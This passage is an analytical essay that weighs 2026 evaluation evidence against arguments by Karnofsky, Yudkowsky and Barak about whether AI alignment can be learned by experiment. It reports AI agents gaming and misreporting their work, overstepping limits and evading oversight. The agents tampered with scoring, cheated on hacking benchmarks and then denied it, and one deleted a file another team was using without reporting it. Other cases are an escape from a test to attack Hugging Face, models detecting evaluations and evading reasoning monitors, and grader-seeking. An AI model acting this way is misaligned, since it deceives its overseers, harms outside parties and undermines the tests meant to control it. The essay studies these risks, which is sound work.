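If solutions usually carry over, two extra years cut the chance of failure from 42% to 14%. A commenter on *The Problem*, which argues that the danger is extreme, estimated about the same reduction, saying that three years of work with near-human AI would make a takeover look a third as likely. If solutions seldom carry over, the same two years help far less, and no amount of time can raise the chance of success above 30%. Karnofsky's 2012 confidence in experiment places him in the lower left of the table. Yudkowsky would choose a much smaller c than either column uses.

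Even the worst odds in the table are better than the under 10% that Karnofsky gave to a carefully proved Friendly AI. But the numbers are invented, and the attempts may not be independent, because researchers who misunderstand a problem can fail at it six times for the same reason.

Nobody knows how much time there will be. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that AI systems might go from recognisably human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up is evidence that the time available is shrinking, but it provides little evidence about c.

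### What tests have caught

Collier cited the response to Microsoft's Sydney chatbot as an example of developers learning from feedback. After Sydney's hostile behavior, developers made such hostility extremely rare by 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. She did not expect the same techniques to be adequate for much more capable systems.

By 2026 outsiders could compare developers on subtler faults. The security start-up Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and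 finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average cheating rate across the scenarios. The company keeps the test questions private to keep them out of training data.

Cheating rates among the 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

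This is fairly strong evidence for the part of Karnofsky's third step about present-day faults. The misbehaviour is visible and measurable, and its rate seems to depend on what developers do. The gap between Google's two models suggests that a company can reduce misbehaviour considerably from one version to the next. However, the Flash models are a smaller and cheaper line, so better training may not explain the whole gap.

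OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had more mixed results. The company reported in November 2026 that the two scored about the same on most of its alignment tests. The newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Testing revealed both changes, as Karnofsky would have hoped, but the newer model did not improve on every kind of honesty.

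Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a bad sign for important ones. That is reasonable, but good behavior on small tasks is much weaker evidence of good behavior on important ones. Yudkowsky notes that you can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. You learn a lot if they steal the ten dollars but little if they return it, because they may understand which sum is worth stealing.

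### What earlier tests missed

A test also finds only what its designers look for. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that developers use to measure dangerous abilities. Each model tried each task under three sets of instructions, and the researchers audited all 1,518 runs individually. One earlier audit had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Under the ordinary instructions, Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, and every model but one cheated. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

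He then told the models to solve the challenges legitimately. The strictest version of the instructions also listed what they must not do and warned that cheating meant failure. Their overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some instructions than without them. The kind of cheating also changed, so a developer who tracked only the most obvious kind would have overestimated the improvement. This moderately supports the worry that patches make faults rarer and harder to see. But another round of testing did discover the problem, so it also shows feedback working, though late.

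In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

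Results like these have made Karnofsky's third difficulty largely out of date. Researchers can now study several AIs that deceive their supervisors instead of guessing how one might behave, which strengthens the case for experiment. It also makes the Lance Armstrong problem more pressing, because evaluators can't rely on a model's own account of its behavior if it cheats and then denies it.

Tests are also becoming more dangerous to run. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cited the attack as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing, before a model's release. It also reported that rapid development and rising computing costs were straining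 evaluators as models became harder to measure.

Barak could count the breach as one of his visible failures of growing size, since nobody died and the industry learned something. But Karnofsky's third step requires the harm from a failed test to stay bearable, and a test that leads to an attack on an outside company starts to resemble a small launch. The incident is weak evidence about whether a future AI would try to overpower humanity, and somewhat stronger evidence that developers can misjudge how well they have confined the systems they test.

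### Behaviour that depends on the examiner

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, also showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. OpenAI reported this in the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

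A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, and the signs of recognition came from OpenAI's evaluations, not Gray Swan's. But these signs still weaken any conclusion drawn from good scores, because they raise the chance that a model with bad intentions would pass. If that chance rises from 5% to 50% in the earlier example, the same pass is much weaker evidence. This moderately supports the fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument. It makes a difference between tested and untested behaviour more plausible, but doesn't show how large the difference is.

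*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 paper by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked more directly at what training teaches. A model's grader and its users usually favour the same behaviour, so good behaviour doesn't show which of them the model is trying to satisfy. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run, taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another, and observed which it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader.

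If that pattern is general, further training can improve a model's test scores partly by making it more attentive to whoever grades it. Such a model might behave well when it expects a grader's approval and less predictably otherwise. This is probably the best evidence so far for a King Lear problem in real systems. It is only moderately strong, because it comes from one training run that included no safety training, and the researchers had to implant the conflicting beliefs. Wanting to please a grader is also very different from wanting to rule the world. But the habit may not stay harmless, since Anthropic found again in August, according to InternetUA, that learned cheating can spread to more serious misbehaviour.

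Højmark and colleagues did find the pattern by experiment, with a method that other researchers can apply to other models. Karnofsky had feared in 2022 that nobody would be able to tell good behaviour from the appearance of it, and the experiment made some progress on that problem. The model they tested could not overpower anyone, and whether the method would still work on one that could depends, again, on how closely the two models resemble each other.

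In 2025 Barak asked what evidence from current AIs might change the minds of people who agree with Yudkowsky. One reader replied that companies should not build stronger models until current ones score close to zero on tests for faults they are capable of avoiding. Another warned against making that the goal, because people would take each drop in the failure rate for progress. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% on one kind of fault comes close to the first reader's standard. That score should reassure anyone who thinks a dangerous AI would usually fail Gray Swan's scenarios, but it gives little reassurance to someone who expects such an AI to recognise the test and pass it. The system card makes that expectation harder to dismiss.
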